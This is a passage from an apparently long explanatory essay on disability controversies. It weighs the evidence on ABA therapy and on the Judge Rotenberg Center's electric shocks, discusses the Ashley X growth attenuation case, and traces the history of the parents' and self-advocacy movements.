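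Nine of the 19 completed an ordinary first-grade class and scored in the normal range or higher on an IQ test. Lovaas described them as having reached normal functioning. Only one of the 40 comparison children did as well. In 1993 he and his colleagues reported that eight of the nine, by then in their early teens, were still doing about as well as other children their age.

No other treatment had come close to these results, and many parents read them as a promise of recovery. But Lovaas had not assigned the children at random. A child got the intensive treatment if enough therapists were available, so the groups may have differed in ways the tests missed, even though their scores were similar at the start. The 1987 paper also doesn't report whether the children were happy, and school placement is a weak measure of recovery because it depends partly on the school's policy and on how hard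 parents press for an ordinary class.

The therapists also punished the children, with a loud "no" or occasionally a slap on the thigh, and Lovaas thought the punishment contributed to the results. Therapists who would never slap a child therefore cannot treat his results as evidence for their own work unless he was wrong about this, in which case the slaps were unnecessary.

### What happened when researchers dropped the weak studies

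In a small randomized trial published in 2000, Tristram Smith and colleagues gave 15 children about 25 hours of therapy a week at first, while the parents of 13 others learned to use the methods themselves. The children in intensive therapy had IQs about 16 points higher on average than the others afterwards, but did not do clearly better in everyday skills or problem behaviour. The trial supports the therapy, though its results fell well short of Lovaas's.

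In *Project AIM* (2020), Micheal Sandbank and colleagues combined 150 reports on treatments for autistic children up to the age of eight, covering more than 6,000 children. Behavioural therapy seemed to help with a wide range of skills when they counted every study, but they found no clear benefit from traditional behavioural therapy when they counted only randomized trials. In those trials, they still found some benefit from developmental therapies, which work through a child's relationship with adults, and from naturalistic ones, which use behavioural techniques during play that the child leads.

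Parents who have given up their evenings and savings for a therapy may see improvement that is not there. Researchers can make the same mistake when scoring a test if they know which children had the therapy. Sandbank and colleagues therefore removed results open to either bias when they updated the analysis in 2023. The update covered 252 studies and more than 13,000 children. The table gives the benefits that remained statistically significant, in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate.

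| Results counted | Traditional behavioural therapy | Naturalistic therapy |
|---|---|---|
| All randomized trials | Emotional difficulties and challenging behaviour: 0.58 | Five kinds of outcome, from 0.16 (language) to 0.38 (autistic traits) |
| Without ratings by parents and teachers | None | Social communication: 0.36; autistic traits: 0.44 |
| Also without results at high risk of bias in scoring | None | Autistic traits: 0.30 |

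The only benefit left in the last row is that children showed fewer signs of autism, which is the outcome that self-advocates value least.

There are few good trials of traditional therapy, so "None" in the table does not mean that it fails. A useful effect could have gone undetected. Behaviour analysts also object that the project left out single-case experiments, which make up most of the research on ABA. In these, a researcher measures one child's behaviour many times while starting and stopping a treatment. They can show convincingly that a treatment stopped one girl hitting herself, but are much less useful for predicting how she will be living ten years later.

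Many clinics still recommend up to 40 hours of therapy a week, so the number of hours matters a good deal to families. In 2024 Sandbank and colleagues examined 144 studies and found no good evidence that children who got more hours did better. The children with the greatest difficulties may have been given more hours, which would hide a benefit, but clinics ought to have better evidence before filling a three-year-old's week with therapy.

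### Whether the therapy causes trauma

Researchers rarely checked whether the treatments did any harm. Kristen Bottema-Beutel and colleagues (2021) reviewed the 150 reports in the first Project AIM analysis and found that only 11 mentioned adverse events, even to say there had been none. A drug trial with such poor records would not persuade anyone that the drug was safe, though missing records are not evidence that the children were harmed either.

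Many activists say that applied behaviour analysis (ABA) causes post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They usually cite *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis* (2018), by Henny Kupferstein. She surveyed 460 people online, both autistic adults and caregivers answering for a child. Among the autistic people who had been through ABA, 46 percent met her threshold for PTSD. She calculated that this group was 86 percent more likely to meet it than those who had not been through ABA.

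The survey cannot support the claim. Kupferstein recruited volunteers online, where people with bad memories of ABA had the most reason to reply. She did not confirm who was autistic or what therapy they had received, and no clinician examined anyone for PTSD. Caregivers had to guess at feelings their children might never have expressed. In a rebuttal published the same year, Justin Leaf and colleagues made most of these points and added that some of the questions were leading. They are behaviour analysts with a stake in the answer, but they were right about the survey. Even with a perfect sample, the results would have been hard to interpret, because children who were struggling or being bullied more may also have been more likely to get therapy.

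Later research has mostly consisted of interviews. For *Autistic experiences of applied behavior analysis* (2023), Laura Anderson talked to seven autistic adults about the therapy they had received as children. Some had learned useful skills, but they also described lasting distress. Interviews like these are good evidence that ABA has hurt some people, but they can't show how many. To find out, researchers would need to follow the children in a randomized trial into adulthood and ask whether the therapy had hurt them. The activists were right that researchers had neglected harm, but they have claimed to know more about its extent than anyone does.

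### The behaviour analysts' reply

Behaviour analysts say that critics are attacking the therapy of the 1980s. In a 2022 reply, Leaf and colleagues argued that therapists now rely overwhelmingly on rewards, choose goals to suit each child, and have no reason to stop harmless hand-flapping. Under the profession's current ethics code, therapists should also seek a client's agreement where they can, even if a parent has consented. Practice has changed, and the self-advocates probably helped to change it. But the code is not evidence of what happens in thousands of clinics and homes, where staff often have only brief training.

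Their better reply concerns dangerous behaviour. Some autistic people bang their heads hard enough to damage their sight, or bite through their own skin. A parent who has to hold a child's arms all day needs more than acceptance. Behaviour analysts begin by working out what triggers the behaviour and what the person gets from it. If a girl hits her head when a teacher hands her a worksheet, and the teacher takes the worksheet away, she learns that hitting her head gets her a rest. The therapist can teach her to hand over a card that means "break" instead, and make sure the card works every time. In 1985 Edward Carr and Mark Durand taught four children with developmental disabilities to ask for help or attention in this way, and their disruptive behaviour fell sharply.

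Self-advocates have long said that such behaviour is often an attempt to communicate, so the two sides agree on this more than their rhetoric suggests. They disagree most about what to do when these methods seem to fail.

### Electric shocks at the Judge Rotenberg Center

The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, is the only institution in the United States known to use electric shocks to control disabled people's behaviour. The state's highest court described the practice in its 2023 ruling *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. Commissioner* (FindLaw). Some residents wear a device that lets staff shock an arm or a leg for two seconds, at 15.25 milliamps in one version and 41 in another. When a staff member sees a forbidden behaviour, a colleague must confirm that it is on the resident's list of such behaviours before anyone sends a shock.

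Families who support the shocks say nothing else worked. They told the court that children had gouged their own eyes or attacked other people, and that earlier programmes had kept these children sedated or tied down. The centre says it uses the device only on people who have run out of other options. It rarely turns anyone away, and for some families it was the only place that would take their child.

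The shocks have not always been a last resort for dangerous behaviour. In 2006 inspectors from New York's education department reported that staff also gave them for minor faults, such as stopping work for more than ten seconds. In August 2007 a former resident phoned the center, posed as a staff member, and got employees to give two residents dozens of shocks in the middle of the night. One woman who had lived there said she could not sleep because she expected a shock whenever she closed her eyes.

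Before using the device on someone who cannot consent, the center must persuade a judge, who decides on that person's behalf, and it must return to court every year. But the state rarely sent anyone to argue against the shocks, and as at Carrie Buck's hearing, the procedure gave little protection when nobody argued the other side. When the state did oppose the shocks in one case in 2014, the judge refused permission.

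State officials preferred to attack the center as a whole, and did it so badly that they ended up protecting it. In 1985 an agency ordered an immediate end to physical punishments. A judge found that the order had no medical basis and that the agency had altered a favourable report to conceal this. The center then won a settlement that let it continue under supervision, which the court approved in 1987. In 1993 another department tried to put the center out of business with repeated unjustified demands, and a judge held the department in contempt. In 2010 officials deleted from an inspection report the finding that the center was in "substantial compliance" with the state's conditions.

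A year later, the state banned the shocks for new residents but let existing ones continue. It also convened a group of experts to write treatment guidelines, and one official told the group's co-chair that the research literature would not matter if the commissioner disliked it. The officials shared the activists' aim and may well have been right about the shocks, but they had decided before they asked the experts. When the state tried to end the settlement, a judge refused, finding that as of 2016 doctors still disagreed about whether the shocks were acceptable for the most severely disabled patients. The highest court upheld her decision in September 2023, but only on the evidence available in 2016, and left the state free to try again.

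Federal regulators had meanwhile reached a different conclusion. The FDA's *Banned Devices; Proposal To Ban Electrical Stimulation Devices* (2024) lists burns, tissue damage, depression, panic and PTSD among the risks. The agency accepted that shocks stop some people's dangerous behaviour at once, but found no good evidence of a lasting effect. It also concluded that therapists had generally succeeded without shocks, even in some of the hardest cases, by finding the cause of the behaviour and teaching an alternative. That finding allows for exceptions, as the families claim their own children were, but the center has had decades to test that claim properly and has published very little. In 2022 the Association for Behavior Analysis International, the field's main scholarly body, opposed using the shocks under any circumstances.

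The FDA first banned the device for this purpose in March 2020. In July 2021 a federal appeals court voted two to one to overturn the ban, as Disability Scoop's *Court Throws Out FDA Ban On Shock Devices* (2021) reports. The judges held that the law did not allow the agency to ban a device for one use while permitting it for others. They did not decide whether the shocks were safe. Congress then changed the law, and in March 2024 the FDA proposed the ban again.

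The FDA has not yet finalized the ban. Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that a decision was due in May 2026. The agency missed that date and proposed November instead, according to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*. November has also passed without a decision, so the center is still allowed to use the device. In 2024, the Administration for Community Living, a federal disability agency, relayed an estimate that about 50 people had the shocks in their treatment plans. In mid-2026, the center put the number at 54 of its 347 residents, according to Puresource News.

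Disability organisations have campaigned against the center for decades, and Congress, a federal agency and most of the relevant profession eventually sided with them, but people there are still getting shocks. The parents who want the treatment could also contest decisions, and they were helped by good lawyers and by the state government's repeated rule-breaking. The residents had the least influence of anyone involved.

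### Testing the double empathy hypothesis

Some autistic activists have also challenged the science of what autism is. Many psychologists attribute autistic people's social difficulties to trouble working out what others think and feel. In *On the ontological status of autism* (2012), the autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other equally badly, but only autistic people are given a diagnosis for it. He called this mutual misunderstanding the double empathy problem.

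Part of the idea has good support. In 2017 Noah Sasson and colleagues showed that non-autistic people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults than of non-autistic adults within seconds of seeing or hearing them, and were less willing to talk to them. The difference disappeared when they read only what the adults had said. Autistic people can therefore be lonely partly because of how others react to them, even if their own social skills are good.

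Milton's idea also suggests that autistic people should communicate better with each other than with non-autistic people. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020). They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three had no autistic members, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. The first person in each chain heard a story and told it to the second, and so on down the chain, while the researchers counted how many details were passed on. The autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones, and the mixed chains lost significantly more details.

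Activists and sympathetic researchers cited the experiment widely. But people in the same chain are not independent, since nobody can pass on a detail that an earlier member forgot. The experiment was therefore closer to a comparison of three chains with three others than to a comparison of 72 individuals, and one forgetful person near the start of a mixed chain could have made a large difference to the results.

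Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with 311 people in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (2025), and the mixed chains passed on as much as the others. The larger study is better evidence, so the prediction that mixed groups communicate less well has failed, at least for this task. The result doesn't support the older theory either, because the autistic chains again did as well as the non-autistic ones. Retelling a story is much simpler than making friends, though, and the participants were all adults who could speak fluently and follow the instructions.

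Paul Hunt argued that researchers must choose between the oppressed and their oppressors. Crompton and colleagues were sympathetic to Milton's idea, and some had built their research on it, but they tested it again with four times as many people and published a result that went against it.

### Who decides what to study

In *What should autism research focus upon?* (2014), Liz Pellicano and colleagues compared British spending on autism research with what people wanted from it. Between 2007 and 2011, 56 percent of the money went to biology, the brain and cognition, 5 percent to services and 1 percent to autistic people's place in society. Autistic adults, parents and professionals mostly wanted more research that would help with daily life. The self-advocates were therefore not alone in this complaint, although surveys like this one mostly miss autistic people who cannot fill them in. Basic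 research may also prove useful later in unpredictable ways, which is a reason to fund some of it but hardly justifies spending only 5 percent on services.

In the United States, self-advocates had some success in changing the language of research policy. Congress passed the Combating Autism Act in 2006 and dropped "combating" from the name in 2014. Autism Speaks, the country's best-known autism charity, removed the word "cure" from its mission in 2016. Research spending changed much less, and studies of the needs of autistic adults still got only a few percent of the total.

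In 2025 the government renewed its focus on the causes of autism. In April the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., promised to identify by September what had caused an "autism epidemic". He said that autism destroys families, and spoke of children who would never hold a job or write a poem. Many autistic adults who had jobs objected, as did some who had published poems. He later said that he had meant only the most severely affected children. Some of their parents thought he had described their lives accurately, and many such parents want a separate category of "profound autism".

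On 22 September 2025 President Trump and Kennedy warned pregnant women against acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, because it might cause autism. The best evidence, a 2024 study of nearly 2.5 million Swedish children by Viktor Ahlqvist and colleagues, was against them. Children whose mothers took the drug in pregnancy were slightly more likely to be autistic than other children, but no more likely than their own siblings who had not been exposed to it in the womb. This suggests that something else about the families explained the difference. On the day of the warning, the National Institutes of Health announced $50 million for 13 projects, mainly to look for the causes of autism and of the rise in diagnoses.

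In November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines do not cause autism, although large studies in several countries had found no link. In January 2026 Kennedy appointed new public members to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee, which advises the government on autism research. Several of them had promoted the idea that vaccines cause autism. Federal law reserves some of the committee's seats for autistic people, a change that self-advocates had wanted, but it lets the health secretary choose who fills them.

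## Ashley X and growth attenuation

Ashley, a girl from Seattle with a severe brain condition, has never been able to say anything about her own treatment, unlike the autistic adults who could tell researchers what behavioural therapy had been like for them as children. At her parents' request, doctors removed her uterus and breast buds in 2004, when she was six, then gave her high doses of oestrogen to keep her small. The press called her Ashley X because her family kept its surname private.

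### What the doctors did

Daniel Gunther, the hormone specialist who treated Ashley, and Douglas Diekema, the ethics consultant on the case, described it in a 2006 medical journal paper, *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability*. They reported that Ashley seemed healthy at birth, but after her first month she had weak muscles, trouble feeding and involuntary movements. Doctors diagnosed static encephalopathy, a brain disorder that does not get worse, but found no cause. At six she could not sit up, walk or speak, and was fed through a stomach tube. She smiled and made sounds when people were affectionate. Her specialists agreed that her mental development, which had never passed an infant's, would not improve significantly.

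She had also begun puberty early and was growing fast. Her parents, who had always cared for her at home, feared that she would become too heavy for them and that her care would end up "in the hands of strangers".

The long bones of the arms and legs grow at the growth plates, which are layers of cartilage near the ends. Cartilage cells multiply and swell there, and bone gradually replaces them. Once bone has replaced all the cartilage, the plate has fused and the bone can't get any longer. *Growth Without GH*, a review, explains that oestrogen makes the cartilage age faster in both sexes. The amounts of oestrogen normal in puberty also speed up growth for a while, which is why adolescents have a growth spurt before they stop growing. Very high doses slow growth and close the plates early.

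Since the 1950s, doctors had given oestrogen to healthy girls who worried about being too tall. Nobody ran a randomized trial of it, and according to *Looking back in time*, a paper on its long-term effects, it worked only moderately well. Most reports put the reduction in height at 2 to 10 centimetres, but those girls had usually started treatment when most of their growth was over. Gunther and Diekema guessed that treating an average five-year-old boy might leave him as much as 60 centimetres shorter and 45 kilograms lighter. Ashley's parents later estimated that the treatment had reduced her adult height by about a fifth and her weight by about two-fifths.

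The main medical danger was blood clots. Two centres that had treated more than 700 tall girls reported only one, a mild case, but people who cannot walk are more prone to clots.

The operations partly dealt with side effects of the oestrogen, which in large doses makes a young girl's breasts grow and her uterus bleed. Without a uterus, Ashley also did not need a second hormone, progesterone, which might have made blood clots more likely. The case for the surgery therefore depended partly on the case for keeping her small. Gunther and Diekema reported the hysterectomy but did not mention the breast surgery, which Ashley's parents described on a blog in January 2007.

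### The parents' reasons

The Washington Protection and Advocacy System's *Investigative Report Regarding the "Ashley Treatment"* (2007) summarises what Ashley's parents wrote. They called discomfort and boredom her biggest challenges. They argued that if she were smaller and lighter, she would be more comfortable lying down, one person could reposition her, and the family could take her on car trips, bring her to meals and cuddle her. They denied choosing the treatment to make their own work easier.

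Ashley's parents also wanted to spare her periods, uncomfortable breasts, and the risk of tumours. They pointed out that disabled women sometimes become pregnant after abuse, and they wrote in an early version of their blog that large breasts could "sexualize" Ashley to a carer.

These last two reasons are much weaker than the ones about lifting. A hysterectomy does not prevent rape, and it rules out pregnancy, one of the signs that could reveal that a woman who cannot speak has been raped. Whether a carer abuses her depends mostly on who is alone with her and how well others supervise that person.

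Gunther and Diekema were more willing to say that the treatment helped the parents too, and they saw no conflict between the parents' interests and the child's. They argued that a child who is easier to carry will probably be moved more often, which gives her more company and stimulation and fewer medical complications.

### The missing court order

Feminist Response in Disability Activism, a group of disabled women, picketed the American Medical Association, according to a 2016 *New York Times Magazine* article reposted by Special Kids. Much of the public was more sympathetic to the family. In an MSNBC poll, nearly 60 percent of respondents seemed to think the treatment was justifiable.

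The Washington Protection and Advocacy System, a watchdog with federal authority to investigate the abuse of disabled people, opened an inquiry four days after the blog appeared. It found that the hospital's ethics committee had supported the treatment but told the parents to get a "court review" of the sterilization. Ashley's father instead gave the doctors a letter from the family's lawyer, who argued that the surgery did not need a court order because sterilization was not its only purpose. The surgeon took this letter as the court review. He checked with the hospital's medical director, who told him to go ahead.

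The state's supreme court had already ruled that only a judge, not the parents, could approve a disabled child's sterilization, after a hearing in which someone with no stake in the outcome argued the child's side. The agency therefore concluded in May 2007 that the hysterectomy had been illegal. It argued that the hormones and breast surgery should require a judge's approval too, though it acknowledged that no Washington statute or case dealt with either.

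The hospital admitted the mistake but disciplined nobody. It agreed not to sterilize disabled people or limit their growth without a court order, to tell the agency whenever anyone asked for either, and to put a disability rights advocate on its ethics committee.

A hearing might not have helped Ashley much if nobody had seriously argued her side, as nobody did at Carrie Buck's. Washington's courts had recognised this danger in an earlier case, in which a court-appointed guardian had agreed to a girl's sterilization without questioning her parents or doctors. The appeal judges called such an appointment a "meaningless gesture". The legal test also fitted Ashley's case badly, because it required proof that the child was likely to have sex that could make her pregnant, now or in the near future. A judge who applied that test strictly to a six-year-old would have refused the hysterectomy without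 considering whether it would make her more comfortable.

### The Seattle compromise

In 2010 the Seattle Growth Attenuation and Ethics Working Group, whose twenty members included Diekema and several critics of the treatment, published a compromise that covered growth attenuation but not the two operations. Most members accepted that limiting a profoundly disabled child's growth could be ethical, because the risks and benefits were similar to those of other decisions that parents make for such children and that reasonable people disagree about. But they thought a parent's request was not enough, and that hospitals should set eligibility criteria, follow a thorough decision-making process, and involve ethics consultants or committees.

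The group also wanted doctors to register and study the cases. *Attenuated Thoughts*, a Hastings Center essay by a longtime critic of surgery to make children look more normal, welcomed that recommendation in particular.

Norman Fost, a paediatrician, objected that the compromise gave too much weight to people who were offended by what another family did. The philosopher Eva Kittay, a member of the group, thought doctors should not offer the treatment at all.

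### Whether it did Ashley any good

Diekema's *Ashley Revisited* reported in June 2026 that Ashley was 28 and living at home. Her parents said she was thriving and were grateful that they could still carry her. This is some evidence that the treatment did not ruin her life. It can't show how much the treatment helped, because nobody knows how she would have fared at full size with the same devoted parents.

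The same problem affects everyone else who has had the treatment. The paediatrician Jeffrey Brosco told American Medical News (2007) that it was still unclear whether such children would benefit. In *Growth Attenuation*, a statement adopted in May 2026, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) says it knows of no studies that have tracked outcomes. There are no good data on whether treated children go out more, live at home longer, or have fewer bedsores or more blood clots. Researchers could compare treated children with similar children whose parents wanted the treatment but could not get it.

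The number of treated children is uncertain. By 2012 Ashley's parents believed there had been at least a hundred. AAIDD cites a survey of paediatric endocrinologists by Pollock and colleagues as evidence that the practice has continued. Diekema now estimates "at least several hundred", though his own hospital no longer offers the treatment. He says the controversy and threats of legal action drove the practice underground, so that families struggle to find willing doctors and nobody can study the results properly.

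He is probably right that opponents made research harder while complaining that there was none. But doctors who treated several hundred children could have published anonymized results, as Gunther and Diekema did for Ashley. Their 2006 paper had said that doctors should ideally give the treatment as part of supervised research.

The philosophical defence of the treatment also depends on the missing evidence. *Disability: A Welfarist Approach* argues that being small could count as an enhancement for someone with Ashley's brain impairment if the claims about her well-being are correct. That conclusion is sensible, but no one has shown that those claims are correct.

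### Kittay's objection

Eva Kittay's daughter, Sesha, has severe cognitive disabilities, and Kittay guesses that Sesha is no more able than Ashley. In *Whose Convenience?* (Kittay and Kittay, 2007), she and her husband Jeffrey wrote that they would never choose the treatment for Sesha but would not judge Ashley's parents, whose situation they knew only from the media. The philosopher Peter Singer had doubted that anyone with an infant's intellect could have dignity, and the Kittays replied that nobody gives people an IQ test before granting them human rights.

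Ashley's parents also appealed to dignity. BioEdge reports that they borrowed the argument that she would have more dignity in a body "more suited to her state of development". People who agree that Ashley has dignity can therefore disagree about whether the treatment respected it.

By 2012 Kittay had become much more critical. That year she wrote a letter to the *Guardian*, which did not print it. The letter appears in *No More Ashley Treatments*, on the blog of the feminist bioethics journal IJFAB. She mainly objected to the claim that people like Ashley "will never know the difference". State institutions used to march residents naked to the showers and hose them down, and staff could have defended this the same way. If that treatment was wrong whether or not the residents noticed, then what doctors did to Ashley's body cannot be justified just because she did not notice.

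This is a good answer to half of Gunther and Diekema's argument. They said that being small would not harm Ashley because she would never hold a job or have a romance. They also said it would bring her closer to her family, and nobody claimed a similar benefit for the hoses. Kittay still needs to deny that the benefit was real or show that it was not worth a permanent change to Ashley's body.

She also argued that severe cognitive disability was the only reason anyone gave for the treatment, although many other people are just as hard to lift. This is slightly unfair, because Gunther and Diekema also required that the child be unable to walk. But nobody proposes to stunt the growth of a paralysed boy with an ordinary mind. Defenders can reply that he would lose much more by being small and might one day object. That is reasonable as long as the doctors are right about how little the cognitively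 disabled child will ever understand.

Kittay doubted that they could be. As a child Sesha liked songs from children's television, but at 43 she preferred Beethoven and Bob Dylan. She and her housemates also grieved when told that a relative had died, which no baby would do. In *Bonsai Babies* (Women With Disabilities Australia, 2020), McDonnell notes that Ashley's parents said she smiled at familiar voices but were not sure she recognised them, and treats this as a contradiction. It sounds more like honest uncertainty, which is still a reason for caution about an irreversible operation. Diekema himself now acknowledges that doctors judge what people understand largely by what they can express, and that new tools may force doctors to reconsider.

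### Hormones in place of help at home

AAIDD calls growth attenuation a medical solution for a societal problem. Kittay similarly argued that families need better equipment and services, and Brosco pointed out that nobody knows whether smaller people get better care. These arguments are convincing as criticism of public policy. Ashley's private insurer approved surgery for which the hospital billed $26,389, while many American families wait years for help at home.

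The argument for better-funded home care is less convincing as advice to one family, who cannot wait for the country to fund it properly. More paid help would also have meant more of the strangers Ashley's parents feared. A mechanical hoist would have let them lift her themselves at any size, and the ethics committee included a wheelchair user who relied on lifts at home. Gunther and Diekema thought that carrying her would be more personal. They were right, but that benefit is modest compared with the burden of two operations and more than a year of hormones.

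### Whether the practice has spread too far

*Devaluing People with Disabilities* (Carlson, Smith and Wilker, 2012), a report by two disability rights organisations, opens with a letter warning that the treatment puts society on a slippery slope towards giving disabled people no value or rights. Gunther and Diekema had tried to guard against this by limiting the treatment to children who could not walk and had profound cognitive impairments.

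More children have had growth attenuation since, including at least one boy, but there is no good evidence that doctors have extended it to less disabled children. Diekema says it has been hard to find out which children doctors accept, so there would be little evidence even if they had. Ashley's case is a better reason for worry, because the hospital's ethics committee correctly asked for a court review and the surgery went ahead without one.

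### Who could speak for Ashley

Ashley's parents wrote that only parents of children like her could fully relate to the subject, and that other people had "no clue" what it was like to be the bedridden child or her carers. The Australian writer Anne McDonald, who had cerebral palsy, replied in a 2007 newspaper column, "I did live the experience" (quoted in Kuusisto, 2007, *Anne McDonald. Don't Call Her a Pillow Angel*). She had grown up in an institution where too little food had stunted her growth, and at 18 she was the size of a four-year-old. She wrote that people treated her as a small child and that she did not recommend it.

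McDonald was right that Ashley's parents had not lived as a bedridden child either. But hunger and neglect had made McDonald small, and she suffered from those as well as from her size, while Ashley had a loving home. McDonald also credited her release to facilitated communication, a disputed method in which a helper supports a disabled person who is spelling out words. If the helper produced the words, the column is not her testimony. A later section examines the method.

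Most of the disabled adults who objected had impairments very different from Ashley's. A lawyer who uses a wheelchair may know how it feels when people lift her carelessly or talk to her as if she were six, but she can't infer from that what Ashley feels. She has a stronger claim to a say in the general rule than to speak for Ashley. Allowing parents and doctors to alter a child's body because of her disability affects how the law protects every disabled child, and disabled adults have good reason to want the limits enforced.

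Ashley's parents had looked after her every day for six years, so they were much better placed to know what pleased or hurt her, but they could not know what she would come to understand at 30. They would also be the ones lifting her, so they stood to gain from the treatment, however sincerely they wanted it for her sake. David Carlson and colleagues argue that a child's rights must be considered separately from her parents' in such cases.

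Other parents with similar experience disagreed with Ashley's parents. Gail Lainhart-Rivas, whose daughter Sarah had the same diagnosis as Ashley, thought that Ashley's parents had decided before they could know who Ashley would become. Kittay wrote that outside the Seattle meetings she had never met a parent of a profoundly disabled child who had any sympathy for the procedure, but the parent of one such child commented under her letter to disagree "100%". Ashley's parents say that thousands of families have contacted them.

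Parents should therefore have the most influence over decisions that depend on reading Ashley's comfort, such as how to position her or treat her pain. Removing her uterus and stunting her growth were irreversible, and those decisions also depended on a prediction about her mind that nobody could check. Washington's law required someone without a stake in the outcome to argue against the hysterectomy before a judge, and that person could have asked the doctors why a hoist would not be enough for lifting her.

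## Parents, self-advocates and the question of who speaks

Ashley's parents said they could speak for her because nobody knew her better. American parents of children with intellectual disabilities had been making the same claim since the 1930s, at first against professionals who thought the children could not learn. Their organisations won those children the right to go to school. As adults, some of the children formed their own organisations and disagreed with parents about where they should live, how they should work and who should decide.

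### What the parents won

In the 1940s one professional might tell a mother to put her disabled son in an institution, while another told her to wait for him to grow out of his disability. *The Reawakening*, the State of Minnesota's history of the parents' movement, includes the experience of Phil Roos, a professional who had a disabled child. His colleagues dismissed his suggestions about his own child but valued the same suggestions when a professional made them about other people's children.

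Parents found one another through newspaper advertisements and met in each other's homes. By 1950 they had 88 groups with 19,300 members. That autumn about ninety people met in Minneapolis and founded the national association that is now The Arc. A professional association had considered absorbing the groups, but its incoming president, Mildred Thomson, thought parents needed their own organisation.

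The Arc's Pennsylvania branch won the movement's best-known case. State law let schools turn away children whom a psychologist judged unable to benefit, and postpone admission until a child reached a mental age of five, which some never would. The families' lawyer, Thomas Gilhool, estimated in *The Uses of Litigation* that 50,000 children with intellectual disabilities were in school in Pennsylvania and another 20,000 to 25,000 were not.

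In January 1971 the association and twelve children sued the state. The association had run its own classes for excluded children for 23 years, so it knew that they could learn. Its expert witnesses told the judges the same, and the state asked to settle after four of the eight had testified. The resulting order, *Pennsylvania Ass'n, Retard. Child. v. Commonwealth of Pa* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 1971), gave schools until September 1972 to offer a suitable free education to everyone aged six to 21 with an intellectual disability. The judges made the order final in May 1972. According to the Public Interest Law Center, a legal charity in Philadelphia, the settlement became the basis of the 1975 federal law that opened schools to disabled children across the country.

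Gilhool conceded that legislators had once had reasonable grounds to think some children could not learn, but argued that the law had to change because those grounds no longer existed. He also predicted that, with an education, 29 out of 30 people with intellectual disabilities could support themselves. That now looks much too optimistic, since most American adults with intellectual disabilities have no paid job, though poor services may partly explain this. The case did not depend on his prediction, because a child who learns to dress herself benefits from teaching even if she never earns a wage.

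The settlement also gave parents the right to a hearing before a school moved their child to a different kind of class. They could read the school's records, get an independent assessment, bring a lawyer or a friend, and question the staff. Schools needed that check, because a study of the Philadelphia area cited by Gilhool found that at least 26 percent of the children in classes for mild intellectual disability, and perhaps as many as 68 percent, did not belong there. But the right to a hearing belonged to the parents, even when the pupil was 20.

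### People First and the wishes of grown children

An early leaflet from the parents' national association was titled *We Speak for Them*. Gunnar Dybwad, a longtime ally of the parents, recalled it in an interview in the State of Minnesota's *The Self-Advocacy Movement* and said that parents now had to learn to listen because their children were learning to speak for themselves.

Parents had helped to teach self-advocates. In the late 1960s Bengt Nirje, who ran the Swedish parents' association, set up clubs in which students without disabilities were expected to let disabled members make their own decisions, including bad ones. The association arranged a weekend course for 16 adults on debating and chairing meetings. The idea spread to Canada, where several people from Oregon attended a conference in 1973 and noticed that the non-disabled advisers did much of the talking. They went home to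 organise their own conference. At a planning meeting, one man tired of the label "mentally retarded" said he wanted to be known as a person first, and the group took the name People First.

On 12 October 1974 Valerie Schaaf, then in her early twenties, opened the first People First convention before more than 500 people on the Oregon coast, according to an article listed in Oregon State University Libraries' *Oregon Histories*. Similar groups formed in other states, and in 1990 they began planning a national body, Self Advocates Becoming Empowered (SABE). According to Carey's *Reimagining Retardation, Transforming Community*, parents and professionals could join SABE, but only disabled people could vote.

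Self-advocates and parents soon opposed each other in court. In 1991 People First of Tennessee sued the Arlington Developmental Center, a state institution where federal investigators had found abuse, neglect and poor medical care. An association of residents' parents and guardians joined the case on the institution's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *People First of Tenn. v. Arlington Developmental Center* records that the state settled in 1996 and acknowledged that it had stopped residents from associating with people of their choice. The parents appealed the settlement and lost. Tennessee decided in 2007 to close Arlington, according to the Public Interest Law Center's *Deinstitutionalization Nationwide*.

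Families won a later ruling in 2010, when a federal judge decided that residents of another Tennessee institution, or their guardians, could choose a large facility even when professionals thought a smaller one would suit them. *Tennessee Judge Rules for Families, against People First and DOJ*, from VOR, an organisation of such families, presents this as a victory for choice. People First had argued against it, which put a movement for self-determination in the odd position of citing professionals' opinions to limit people's options. But a guardian's choice may not be the resident's, and VOR's argument is much stronger for residents who had chosen for themselves. The victory did not last, as all four of the state's institutions had closed by 2017, according to the State of Tennessee's *Haslam, Payne Announce End of Court Oversight*.

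Research mostly supports the self-advocates on institutions. In the 1980s, James Conroy and Valerie Bradley followed people who left Pennhurst, a notorious institution in Pennsylvania. Those who left gained more skills than similar people who stayed, and most of the families who had opposed the move came to approve of it. But the parents' fears about safety had some basis. In California in the 1990s, David Strauss and colleagues found that people who had moved out of institutions died at a rate about 50% higher than expected. Other researchers disputed the finding, and studies elsewhere, including at Pennhurst, found no such increase.

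Self-advocates also want to close sheltered workshops, where disabled people work apart from others, often for very little. Since 1938 federal law has let approved employers pay disabled workers less than the minimum wage if their disability makes them less productive. SABE's *Position on Employment* (2009) describes people in their fifties sitting in workshops "looking at the wall", and some earning 45 cents an hour or less. It called for these wages to end by 2012. SABE blamed some families for holding people back out of fear of losing benefits. It also admitted that too few self-advocates were speaking up about workshops, and that people who left missed the company of their friends.

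The government proposed in December 2024 to phase out the low wages, then withdrew the plan in July 2025. The House Committee on Education and Workforce (2025) had urged the withdrawal, citing families who valued the jobs. The main reason given in the Department of Labor's *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2025) was that only Congress could end the scheme. Officials also argued that some people still seemed to need it, since 40,579 workers remained on these wages in 2024, down from about 424,000 in 2001. That inference is weak, because employers may keep paying low wages to people who could get better jobs. But the fall in numbers does not show that the people who left found better jobs. Colin Killick, director of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network, said he was deeply disappointed by the withdrawal, according to Disability Scoop's *Trump Administration Squashes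 Plan To End Subminimum Wage Employment* (2025).

### Autism Speaks

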